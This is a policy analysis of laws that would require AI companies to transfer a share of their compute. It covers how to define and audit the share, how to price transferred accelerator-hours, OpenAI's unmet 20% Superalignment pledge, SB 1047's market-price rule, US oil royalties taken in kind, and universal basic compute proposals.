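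A law can set the share as a percentage of a company's national or global fleet. If a company has 100,000 identical accelerators, with 10,000 of them in the country that passes the law, five per cent of the national fleet is 500. Five per cent of the global fleet is 5,000, or half of what the company has in the country. A national fleet is easier to inspect, but a company can limit its size by building its next data centre abroad and serving the same customers over the internet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the location of a cluster doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

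**Installed or planned capacity.** Companies announce capacity years before it exists. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. A 5 per cent share of that would be 500 megawatts, more than a quarter of all the compute OpenAI had in 2025. Planned capacity is a poor base for a duty that starts immediately, though a government could use it to reserve a share of a future site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* argues that electricity has overtaken chips as the main limit on AI development, so a company may own accelerators that it can't yet switch on, and a rule based on installed capacity has to define whether those count. The simplest rule is to count a chip from the day it first has power and a network connection.

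A company's duty can be set as a share of its compute on a fixed date or of its current total. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, so the choice of date can make the duty several times larger or smaller. A fixed date gives both sides a known number to plan with, but the duty then shrinks as a share of a growing company's compute. Using the current total keeps the percentage constant, but if the regulator measures it only once a year, the company can delay a large delivery of chips until the day after the measurement. An average over the year is harder to manipulate.

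### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI ran into almost all of these problems with a promise it wrote itself. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for solving that problem. It described the team as the company's main research bet, but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". The promise was voluntary and concerned OpenAI's internal use of compute, but it needed the same definitions as a transfer obligation.

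The phrase "secured to date" limited the base to compute secured by July 2023, but it was unclear whether this included machines under contract for later or only those already running. The announcement also didn't specify a unit, so the 20% could have referred to chips, hours or performance.

Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions.

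One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest at the end. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 accelerators by July 2023 (an invented figure), the possibilities would be:

| Reading | Accelerators for the work | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 2,000 throughout | 8,000 accelerator-years |
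| 5% in every year | 500 throughout | 2,000 accelerator-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 100, then 1,700 | 2,000 accelerator-years |

The most generous reading gives four times as much compute as the others. Under the last reading, the team would have had 100 accelerators until the summer of 2026 and would have received most of its compute when the chips were at least three years old.

The fixed date also made the promise much smaller than it sounded. By Friar's figures, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 compute is 40 megawatts, about 7% of what the company had in 2024 and 2% of what it had in 2025. The calculation is approximate because her figure for 2023 may not match what OpenAI had secured by July of that year.

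OpenAI's later statements changed both the base and the recipient. Five members of the US Senate (2024) asked whether the company would honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources, leaving out the words "secured to date". OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. Its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Safety work across the company is much broader than superintelligence alignment and could include work on the safety of existing products, which the 2023 announcement had described as separate from the new team's job.

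In April 2026 the trade newsletter Tech Brew, summarising a magazine investigation, reported that the team had received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI fell short on quality as well as quantity. But it may still have kept its literal promise, because on the 5%-a-year reading the pledge came to about 10 megawatts, or 1.7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, which is within the reported range. The reports are good evidence that the team received far less than it expected, but they can't show that the company as a whole will miss its target, which it has never defined and has until July 2027 to meet.

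OpenAI could have made its pledge checkable with only slightly more text. It could have promised the Superalignment team 20% of the accelerators that it had the right to use on 5 July 2023, available in every quarter until July 2027, and promised to publish the number.

### Quality terms

The right number of accelerators can still be nearly useless if they are badly connected or available only at odd times. A transfer duty therefore needs a service level agreement with at least five terms.

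The agreement should first specify how many accelerators must work together as one block and how fast the links between them must be. It should also guarantee the availability of the whole block. If each of 5,000 accelerators is available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 5,000 will work at once less than 1% of the time. The agreement should therefore require the company to supply spares. About a dozen would nearly always be enough to replace the accelerators that are out of action.

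Memory determines the minimum number of chips a model needs to run. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight uses 8 bits. Four GB300s with 288 gigabytes each can hold it, but it would take thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A chip's name may not be enough to determine how much memory it has. Because memory is scarce, Nvidia is reportedly testing versions of its future Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. The agreement should state how much memory each chip has and how fast the chip can read it.

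A company can provide guaranteed capacity, which the recipient keeps for the agreed period, or interruptible capacity, which the company can take back when it needs the machines. Suppose a training job saves its progress once an hour and the company interrupts it every four hours. Each interruption destroys half an hour of work on average, and restarting might take another 15 minutes. The recipient loses 45 minutes in every four hours, or 19% of its time, although the company would record nearly full delivery. Interruptible machines suit short experiments that are easy to restart, so a law might accept them but count them for less than guaranteed ones.

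The agreement should set a maximum waiting time. A recipient with a right to 5,000 accelerators "subject to availability" is in much the same position as the Superalignment team, which could ask for more compute but had no right to receive it. The agreement could require the company to start a job within, say, three days, and to add hours at the end if it starts late. More simply, it could give recipients the same priority in the queue as the company's own researchers. This works only if the company has a single queue that includes its best machines. Friar says OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and uses cheaper infrastructure for high-volume work, so "the same treatment" could mean access to either kind.

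Software and support are easy to forget because the company's own engineers take them for granted. Code written for Nvidia's chips often needs substantial changes to run well on Google's or Amazon's. A small university may need an engineer for its first month more than it needs another hundred chips. Accelerators also need ordinary processors and storage to supply them with data. Li and colleagues cite a study by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which found that bottlenecks in processors or connections made some of its accelerators unusable even when demand was high.

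These terms cost the company money, and a long list of them would favour providers that already serve outside customers. A developer that has never rented out a machine would have to set up customer accounts, billing records and a help desk. For small transfers, it would often be cheaper to let the developer pay a cloud provider for equivalent capacity.

### Checking that the capacity arrived

An auditor can begin by checking whether the reported compute is physically possible. In a 30-day month, 5,000 accelerators can provide at most 3.6 million accelerator-hours, so a company that reports 4 million has made a mistake or is lying. Li and colleagues applied this check to their Shanghai site. Its machines were rated at 59.5 of the paper's standard units and were in use 78% of the time, which gives about 33,400 unit-hours in a month, close to the 33,000 on the bill. The billed amount was therefore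 possible, but this check doesn't show that customers received what they paid for.

Scheduler logs give more detail. The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to machines, and it can record which accelerators ran each job and when the job started and stopped, without revealing what the recipient was calculating. The company controls these logs, so the recipient should keep its own, and the auditor should compare the two. Both should include requests that the company refused or delayed. Otherwise, the auditor can't distinguish a recipient whose requests were refused from one that made none.

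Electricity meters are harder to falsify, and an outside technician can read them. Their readings can show that a building was running at full power on a day when the company reported a breakdown. But they can't show who was using the chips, because a chip draws the same power whether it is working for a university or its owner. They also can't show whether the calculations were useful.

Performance tests can reveal slow chips and poor connections. The auditor runs a standard task on the recipient's machines and compares the result with the agreed speed. Datasheets aren't an adequate substitute. When Li and colleagues rated chips from both datasheets and an empirical calibration, the results differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% in the other direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. They are promoting their own unit, and nobody can reproduce their calibrated ratings from datasheets alone,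 so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

Companies can prepare for a test they know in advance. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a public benchmark for AI chips, warns that participants in other benchmarks often submit software built specially for the test. An auditor can reduce this problem by running the recipient's ordinary jobs as the test and giving no notice.

An auditor can detect poor delivery with unannounced checks on a small part of the fleet. Suppose a company fails to deliver the agreed quality in 5% of accelerator-hours, spread at random. The chance that *n* random checks all miss the failures is 0.95^*n*, so 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number is the same for 5,000 accelerators as for 500,000. If failures affect only 1% of hours, the auditor needs 299 checks for the same chance. Clustered failures, such as a bad week every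 December, are easier to miss unless the checks cover the whole year.

The penalty has to rise as the chance of getting caught falls. If a company saves $10 million by delivering less than it owes, and the auditor has a one-in-five chance of noticing, the fine must be above $50 million for the expected fine to exceed the saving. Li and colleagues apply the same principle by tying the frequency of spot checks in their system to what a provider could gain from overstating its capacity.

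The base is harder to audit than the transfer. A recipient will complain if its machines don't work, but no one outside the company is likely to notice if 20,000 accelerators are missing from its declaration. An auditor can compare the declaration with purchase invoices, chip suppliers' sales records and electricity bills. For rented chips, the owner and the user can each file a report, and the two should match. These checks work best in the regulator's own country, since it may have no power to inspect data centres or demand invoices abroad. A global base would therefore depend partly on the company's own reporting or on help from foreign governments.

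Some disputes will remain even with perfect records. If a recipient leaves its machines idle for a month, the logs can show that they were available and unused, but whether the company has delivered anything depends on whether the law counts hours offered or hours used. Counting hours offered lets the company offer them at short notice during the university holidays, when academic recipients may be unable to use them. Counting only hours used penalizes the company for the recipient's poor planning, and recipients may run pointless jobs to keep their allocation. A reasonable compromise is to count unused hours as delivered only if the company offered them at least a month in advance and met every quality term.

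## How to price transferred compute

A company and a recipient can agree on how many accelerator-hours the company transferred and still value them very differently. The difference matters if a law lets the company pay money instead of delivering compute, or requires it to contribute compute worth a stated sum.

### Five values for the same hours

An accelerator-hour has at least five values:

- Supply cost is what the company spends to provide the hour, including a share of the chip's purchase price.
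- Market rent is what customers actually pay for similar capacity.
- List price is what a provider advertises, before any discounts.
- Opportunity cost is what the company could have earned from the hour by using or selling it.
- Worth to the recipient is the amount of cash it would accept instead.

Supply cost is the easiest to estimate from outside. An H100 bought for $34,000 and run continuously for five years costs 78 cents an hour. If it draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 14 cents. Another 28 cents for the building, network and staff would bring the total to $1.20. This leaves out interest on the purchase price, and each useful hour costs more if the chip sometimes stands idle.

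The table values 10 million accelerator-hours, or about 1,140 accelerators for a year, at invented but plausible prices.

| Value | Per hour | 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cost | $1.20 | $12 million |
| Market rent | $2.50 | $25 million |
| List price | $6.00 | $60 million |
| Opportunity cost if the machines would have been idle | $0.14 | $1.4 million |
| Opportunity cost if the company needs them for its own models | $4.00 | $40 million |
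| Worth to a university | $1.10 | $11 million |

The university's figure is based on the assumption that it would have rented 3 million of the hours anyway, so the transfer saves it $7.5 million. It uses the other 7 million hours for experiments that it values at only 50 cents an hour. A start-up that couldn't find a connected cluster anywhere might value the same hours at more than the market rent.

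Opportunity cost can exceed market rent when chips are scarce, and prices in 2026 are consistent with scarcity. Customers usually expect a discount for committing to a long contract, but Silicon Data (2026), a company that sells compute price data, found that long contracts were barely cheaper than renting on demand and sometimes cost more. A guaranteed year of machine time can therefore be worth more than its on-demand price.

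If the machines would have been idle, the company pays only for the extra electricity, because it has already bought the chips. It could give away 10 million idle hours at a cost of $1.4 million and report a contribution of $25 million. But a company can rarely predict a whole year of idle time, and once it has guaranteed the hours to a recipient, it can't sell them to a last-minute customer.

Credits that expire add another gap between the value a company announces and the value recipients get. Suppose a company issues $60 million of cloud credits at its list price of $6 an hour, and recipients use 40% of them before the deadline. They receive 4 million hours, which would rent for $10 million and cost the company $4.8 million to supply. The company can still announce a $60 million programme. A law that counts credits should count them when recipients spend them, not when the company issues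 them.

### Contributions and buy-outs

Suppose one law requires a company to contribute compute worth $30 million, and another requires 10 million hours of compute but lets the company pay instead. A higher price per hour reduces the hours the company must contribute under the first law but raises the buy-out payment under the second.

| Price in the law | Hours that count as $30 million | Payment instead of 10 million hours |
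|---|---|---|
| Supply cost, $1.20 | 25 million | $12 million |
| Market rent, $2.50 | 12 million | $25 million |
| List price, $6.00 | 5 million | $60 million |

A company would prefer to price its contribution at its list price and its buy-out at its supply cost. If both laws allowed this, it could meet the contribution requirement with 5 million hours and buy out of the other law's requirement for $12 million, which would rent only 4.8 million hours at the market price.

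Market rent is the best starting point for both, since it is close to what the recipient would pay elsewhere. A buy-out should probably cost slightly more, because the recipient or a public agency has to find a new provider and negotiate a contract. Even at that price, companies will choose whichever option costs them less. If the buy-out price is $2.50 an hour, a developer with an opportunity cost of $4 will pay, while a cloud provider with idle machines will deliver. Recipients would therefore tend to get money instead of machine time when compute is scarce.

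### Rental price indices

Actual prices in October 2026 were close to some of the invented ones, but they varied with the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transactions at specialist cloud companies, which stood at $2.74 an hour, with a sample of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, which had a median of $3.53. At those prices, 10 million H100-hours were worth $27.4 million or $35.3 million.

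The newer B200 rented for about $5.86 an hour, according to Silicon Data figures in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's article *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. At that rate, ten million hours were worth $58.6 million. The revenue estimate used earlier for new data centres like Abilene implies about $5.50 an hour, so two separate methods give similar rents for recent chips.

Silicon Data publishes daily prices for several chips, including the H100 and B200. According to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, the company collects rates from cloud companies, data centres that house other firms' machines, and private rentals, then converts them into a standard hourly price. It also estimates rents up to 36 months ahead by comparing the prices of contracts of different lengths. For example, a one-year contract that costs more per hour than a short rental may mean that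 customers expect rents to rise, or only that they are paying extra for certainty.

CME Group, a US exchange company, wants to sell futures based on these indices. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date, which protects a buyer if the price rises. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes contracts for 730 accelerator-hours, or one chip for one month, available up to three years ahead. They settle in cash, so nobody delivers compute. If a transfer law tied its buy-out price to the H100 index, a company that owed 10 million hours could buy about 13,700 contracts. A one-dollar rise in the hourly rent would add $10 million to its buy-out, but the contracts would pay it about the same amount.

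As of 5 December 2026, CME hasn't been able to launch its compute futures. It had planned to start trading on 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, extended its review in September. In November CME agreed to a further 60 days, and trading is not expected before 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Smaller venues moved sooner. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* describes bets in May on the B200's rental price at Kalshi, a prediction market. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review, saying Kalshi already offered a similar product.

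The CFTC's concerns about compute price indices apply equally to a transfer law that relies on one. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) points out that companies negotiate most large deals privately and rarely disclose the price. Some indices therefore depend on rates that providers post, or on trades in markets that a few firms dominate. Prices also vary widely by provider, region and type of contract, so an average price may not fit the capacity that a particular recipient gets.

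Uncertainty about the price of compute could change the value of a large transfer by tens of billions of dollars a year. The CFTC cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Five per cent of those services would be worth between about $22 billion and $65 billion a year.

An obligated company would also have a strong motive to lower the index. At OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, a 5% duty would have come to about 760 million H100-hours a year, so each 10-cent change in the index would have changed its annual buy-out by about $76 million. According to 金融界, Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that on-demand markets have so few trades that moving the price would be cheap. The finance professor Tomasz Piskorski added that related companies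 could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand. To lower a buy-out, they could instead rent machines to each other at artificially low prices.

The index publisher can have its own financial interests. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to have three of its teams trade compute futures. A regulator should be wary of relying on one private index for a payment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, although these ties aren't evidence of manipulation.

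A benchmark can be useful even if it is based on a thin market. The Al Bayan article notes that West Texas Intermediate, the American oil benchmark, accounts for only a small share of world production but still guides prices elsewhere. It contrasts this with attempts from 1999 to trade internet bandwidth, which varied so much in quality and reliability that traders struggled to agree on a standard product. That market collapsed along with its main backer, Enron. Accelerator-hours have similar quality problems, though naming the chip and using the service terms described earlier would remove some of them.

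A government can also require companies to disclose their private contracts, which index publishers can't do. It could calculate an average rent from deals for similar chips, weight each deal by its number of hours, leave out trades between related companies, and average the result over a year. This would be slower than a daily index, but a duty that companies settle once a year doesn't need a daily price.

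### California's market-price rule

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included a rule for valuing compute. The bill would have allowed fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It based that cost on the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the time of training.

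For a $100 million training run, the maximum fine would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The company would have paid in money, not machine time. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, $10 million would rent 4 million accelerator-hours.

Using market prices stopped a developer with its own chips from lowering the maximum fine by reporting a low internal cost. If the $100 million run took 40 million accelerator-hours at a market price of $2.50 each, the same hours at an internal cost of $1.20 would total $48 million, and a 10% limit on the fine would fall from $10 million to $4.8 million.

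The same valuation helped decide which models the bill covered. Until 2027, a newly trained model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill didn't define the average, which could have meant the price of on-demand rentals or of long contracts, for all chips or only the type used in training. For the threshold, the developer was to make a reasonable assessment of the cost. The clause on fines didn't name anyone to do the calculation, so a court would probably have had to choose between rival estimates.

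At October 2026 prices, a run of 40 million H100-hours would cost $110 million using the transaction price or $141 million using the median advertised rate, both above the threshold. A run of 32 million hours would cost $88 million or $113 million, and only the second figure is above the threshold, so the choice of price would determine whether the bill applied.

Timing could matter even more. The H100's hourly rent fell from a peak of $8 in early 2024 to less than $2 in late 2025, Al Bayan reports. The 40-million-hour run would have cost $320 million at the peak and less than $80 million in late 2025, too little for the bill to cover it. The bill adjusted its dollar threshold each year for consumer price inflation, which would have done almost nothing to offset a 75% fall in the price of compute.

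### How a fixed duty loses value

A duty to provide a fixed number of hours on a specified chip model would normally lose value as better chips arrive. Accountants often assume a chip loses the same amount of value each year for six years. If rental prices followed that pattern, 10 million hours worth $25 million in the first year would be worth $12.5 million three years later.

Chip rents didn't follow six-year depreciation in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn, a price-data company. Since January, the H100's rent had risen by 35%, the B200's by 120% and the H200's by 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Every model in the comparison rented for between 9% and 143% more than six-year depreciation would predict. Andreessen Horowitz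 supports a market in compute futures and Ornn has a deal with an exchange to develop one, so both benefit from interest in these prices. But the rise in rents fits the shortage of chips that AI companies describe.

A fixed amount of transferred compute can rise in monetary value while shrinking as a share of what leading developers use. Ten million H100-hours equalled 26 hours of OpenAI's entire computing capacity in January 2025, but less than six hours by December. A university that received this allocation in both months could run the same experiments each time, but by December it would have fallen much further behind leading developers.

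Legislators could adjust the duty in several ways, depending on what they want to protect.

Setting the duty as a fixed amount of money protects the company's budget. A $25 million duty provides 10 million hours of compute at $2.50 an hour. If the rent rises to $5, recipients get only 5 million hours, just when they would struggle to rent more themselves. If rents fall, they get more hours.

Requiring a fixed number of hours on a recent chip protects the quality of the compute transferred. The law could specify the chip model that accounted for most of the company's purchases in the previous year, so recipients would move to new hardware about a year after the company did. Recipients would then get more computation from each hour, but the company would give up machines that are worth more.

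If the company could choose between old and new chips, the law would need an exchange rate. At October rents, one B200-hour is worth about 2.1 H100-hours, so 10 million H100-hours would convert to 4.7 million B200-hours. If the law based the rate on performance instead, and the B200 did 2.5 times as much work, the company would owe 4 million B200-hours. Those hours would rent for $23.4 million, compared with $27.7 million for the original H100-hours, so the company would prefer to deliver the newer chips. The EU will need a similar exchange rate when it converts the leftover value of its gigafactory hardware into access time.

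A duty that kept pace with the whole industry would be much more demanding. The world's peak 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate, a duty of 10 million H100-hours would have to rise to about 176 million after three years to remain the same share of the total. A company growing more slowly than the industry would have to give up a larger percentage of its machines every year.

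Defining the transfer as a percentage of the company's current performance avoids this and is the simplest form of indexing for a large transfer. For a small transfer, the cost of measuring the whole fleet each year may be hard to justify, and a fixed number of hours on a recent chip would be good enough.

### When the US took royalties in oil and gas

The US government has experience taking a share of production instead of money. Companies that extract oil and gas from federal land and waters owe it a percentage of what they produce, called a royalty. Most paid in cash, but the Minerals Management Service, then part of the Interior Department, could take the oil or gas itself. It could sell this share or pass it to other federal agencies, according to *Mineral Revenues* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

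Suppose a company produces 80,000 barrels of oil and owes the government one-eighth as a royalty. If it pays in cash, the government has to determine the oil's value. At $60 a barrel the royalty is $600,000, but a company that sells to its own refinery can set a lower price and pay less. If the government takes 10,000 barrels instead, it can find out the price by selling them rather than trusting the company's figure, but it still has to know how much the company produced.

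Auditors found problems with how the Minerals Management Service checked production quantities, which companies reported themselves. The service compared oil reports with third-party pipeline data, but its checks on gas were weaker, and GAO concluded in 2008 that the service couldn't be as confident of receiving all the gas it was owed. GAO recommended using third-party production data for gas too, including data from a verification system elsewhere in the agency. The service collected over $9 billion in oil and gas royalties in the 2007 fiscal year, in cash and in kind, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2008).

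The financial benefit of taking oil and gas instead of cash was also uncertain. GAO's *Mineral Revenues*, a 2004 follow-up, reports that in-kind gas sales in the Gulf of Mexico raised revenue by $4 million, or 2% of $210 million. But the Minerals Management Service had analysed the sales of only 11% of the gas and 57% of the oil it had taken in kind since the pilots began. It had few staff for the work, and no rule required it to examine every sale. Errors in estimating what companies would have paid in cash could erase a gain that small. Four years later, GAO was still asking for better calculations of the programme's costs and benefits.

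In September 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees who marketed the government's oil under the programme had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had sexual relationships with people in the industry. A year later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would phase out the programme and return to cash royalties.

The government could at least store the products it sold and compare their prices with public benchmarks. An agency that resold accelerator-hours could do neither. It might also depend heavily on the few companies that own most AI compute for information about prices and quality. Separating the staff who sell the hours from those who check deliveries would reduce the risk, as would publishing the price of every sale.

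## Why take compute instead of money or company shares

A government can tax AI companies in money and use the revenue to rent accelerators for universities, start-ups or anyone else. The argument for taking compute directly has four premises: compute is scarce, the intended recipients can't readily buy it, they can use it well, and a direct transfer reaches them better than cash. A shortage makes most of these premises more plausible but also makes the transfer more expensive for the company.

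### The four premises in a shortage and a glut

Sam Altman said in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*) that compute might become the most precious commodity in the world. Chip rents rose during 2026, which fits that view, but the H100's rent had fallen by about three-quarters over the previous two years. A legislature could easily pass a transfer law during a shortage and see it take effect in a glut. The company would then lose little by sharing its idle machines, but recipients could rent the same hours cheaply elsewhere. In a shortage, the hours are worth much more to recipients, but every hour they receive is taken from the company's own researchers or paying customers, because a transfer creates no new chips.

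Recipients may be unable to buy compute because they can't afford it or because nobody will sell it to them. Money would help a university that can't pay $2.50 an hour, but it may not help one that has $25 million and still faces an eighteen-month wait for a connected cluster. This second problem arises mostly during shortages, when providers can choose their customers. Frazier (2026) writes in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that the largest American companies are first in line for more AI use and are ready to pay millions for it.

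Cash grants can also raise the price of compute if the programme is large and the supply of chips is fixed in the short term. A grant to buy 10 million accelerator-hours wouldn't, since that is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI's end-2025 machines could provide in a year. Grants to buy 5% of a whole country's compute probably would, and part of the money would go to chip owners through higher prices.

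How well recipients can use compute depends more on their engineers and data than on how scarce compute is. But using it badly wastes much more in a shortage, when the company could have used the machines itself.

The hardest premise to defend is that a direct transfer works better than cash. A university might spend an unrestricted grant on a new building, but a grant restricted to compute would prevent this without taking machines from anyone. Direct transfer has a clear advantage only when money can't buy the capacity, for example because the best clusters belong to developers that don't rent them out. This should be rare in a well-supplied market.

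All four premises can therefore hold for a skilled research group that can't find a connected cluster during a shortage, but they fail for most recipients in a glut. A law could let the recipient choose between machine time and its rental value to deal with this. Recipients would tend to take machine time when it was hard to find and money when it wasn't. If companies had the choice instead, they would tend to hand over money during a shortage and machine time during a glut.

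### Why economists usually prefer cash

Economists usually prefer cash because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. In the pricing example, 10 million hours were worth $40 million to a company short of chips and $11 million to a university. If the company kept the hours and paid the university their market rent of $25 million, the company would be $15 million better off and the university $14 million better off. If suitable hours were available, the university could still rent the 3 million it wanted for $7.5 million and spend the other $17.5 million on staff or equipment.

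*Controlling the capital after AGI*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Trammell and Ho (2026), gives three reasons why a transfer in kind might still be better than cash. The paper is about how to share wealth in a future economy where AI can do most work, but the reasons also apply to compute.

- People may spend cash badly. This is a weak argument for giving compute to a university, which can hire experts to plan its budget.
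- The recipient's choices may affect other people. A group that finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used model helps everybody, but it considers mainly its own benefit when deciding how much compute to buy, so it may buy too little.
- The government may be able to provide something more cheaply in bulk. One agency could negotiate for a block of 5,000 connected accelerators more easily than fifty laboratories could each negotiate for 100.

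The second and third reasons are good arguments for giving people compute, but not for collecting it from companies, because the government could collect money and buy compute with it.

| | Give out money | Give out compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Collect money** | A tax pays for cash grants | A tax pays for rented accelerators |
| **Collect compute** | An agency sells the hours and spends the proceeds | A company provides machine time to researchers |

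Governments have collected taxes in goods that they wanted to use. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz) describes a Maryland tax that oyster companies paid in shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. Collecting shells made sense, but the state could also have taxed the companies in cash and bought shells, unless sellers had refused or the purchase had driven up the price. Before a government takes compute, it should ask whether companies would refuse to sell it and whether buying it would drive up the price.

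### Universal basic compute

In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. He had earlier backed a basic income experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Under his compute idea, everybody would get part of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research, TechSpot reported. He said people would own "part of the productivity", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

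Altman didn't say whether people would get machine time or only the use of GPT-7. Use of GPT-7 seems more likely because he named a particular model. In that case, OpenAI would decide what the model could do, which requests it refused and when to replace it.

Each person's portion would also be small. Dividing all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equally among about 340 million Americans would have given each person roughly 45 H100-hours a year, worth about $120 at October 2026 rental prices. Dividing 5% of it would have given each person about $6 worth a year. That is too little to matter to most people, but a research institute could do a lot with the whole 5%.

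In 2026 Altman said he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that Altman now favours some form of collective ownership, which could be in compute, equities or something else. Owners of compute could rent out their accelerators and share the income, but unlike people receiving an allowance, they would have to replace the chips every few years or end up with nothing. A company can use part of its income to buy new chips, so its shareholders don't need to arrange this themselves.

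Weeks objects that a safety net built on private companies' compute could make citizens dependent on those companies, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead. This is a strong objection to an allowance that works with only one model, because people couldn't take their allowance elsewhere if, for example, OpenAI raised its prices or restricted what GPT-7 would answer.

### A public allowance of model use

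Frazier's proposal, a "token floor", is meant to avoid that dependence. The US Treasury would buy model use in bulk from certified providers and give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any of them. Congress could fund it by charging the largest model developers a share of their revenue, or by redirecting money from an existing fund for phone and internet access. Because providers would have to compete for people's tokens, users would have more power than they would with a slice of GPT-7.

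Under the token floor, companies would pay money and choose whether to sell tokens to the Treasury, so it isn't a compute-transfer obligation. In a shortage, the Treasury would have to compete for capacity, and a fixed budget would buy fewer tokens. A legal duty to supply the tokens would avoid this but leave less capacity for the companies' other customers.

Frazier's example is a taqueria owner in Texas whose landlord uses AI to draft an eviction notice, while her free chatbot limits her to five exchanges. A token allowance would help her, but so would cash, which she could spend on a chatbot subscription or a lawyer. The best argument for tokens is that some people don't yet know how useful a good model could be and wouldn't spend cash on one. That argument should weaken as more people try AI.

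### What happens if people can resell their allowance

An allowance that people can freely resell works much like cash. Suppose everyone gets model use that sells for $20 a month. Ana already spends $50 a month on AI, so she now pays only $30. Ben uses $5 of his allowance and sells the rest for $15. Both are $20 better off, and both would make the same choices if they got $20 in cash instead.

Resold compute would go to the highest bidders, probably companies that already use a lot of AI. If the aim was to spread the use of compute more widely, resale would largely defeat it. Altman's version might give people more income without changing who uses the machines.

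An allowance and cash still differ in three ways. Brokers would charge a fee to resell an allowance, and the fee could take up much of a small one. The allowance's value would follow the price of AI, so if prices fell by 75%, Ben's and Ana's allowances would each be worth $5 instead of $20. If prices tripled, Ana could still run the same number of requests, which a fixed cash payment wouldn't guarantee.

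A ban on resale would stop Ben's allowance from going to a large company, but his unused $15 would be wasted. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since Ben could accept money to run other people's requests. Letting people donate unused compute to research, as Altman suggested, would reduce the waste without turning the allowance into cash. But if the government mainly wants more cancer research, giving the compute to cancer researchers would be simpler.

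### How much control the public gets

In 2026, American politicians and economists paid far more attention to taxes and public shareholdings than to compute transfers. Trammell and Ho rank such schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. Cash payments give very little, because citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who regulate and tax them. A state-owned investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund) gives more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder. Shares that citizens own directly give still more, because citizens can vote as shareholders without relying on the state.

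| Proposal | What the public gets | Who bears the risk | What the public controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or token tax | Money every year | The treasury, if AI use falls or moves abroad | Only what laws and taxes can achieve |
| Public allowance of model use | Answers from a choice of models | Taxpayers or users, depending on who bears price rises | Which provider to use |
| 5% of company shares | A small part of any dividends | The public fund and other shareholders | At most 5% of votes |
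| 50% of company shares | Half of any dividends | The public fund and other shareholders | Enough votes to block decisions |
| Free use of 5% of accelerators | Machine time | The company if rents rise, recipients if the hours lose value | What runs on those machines |

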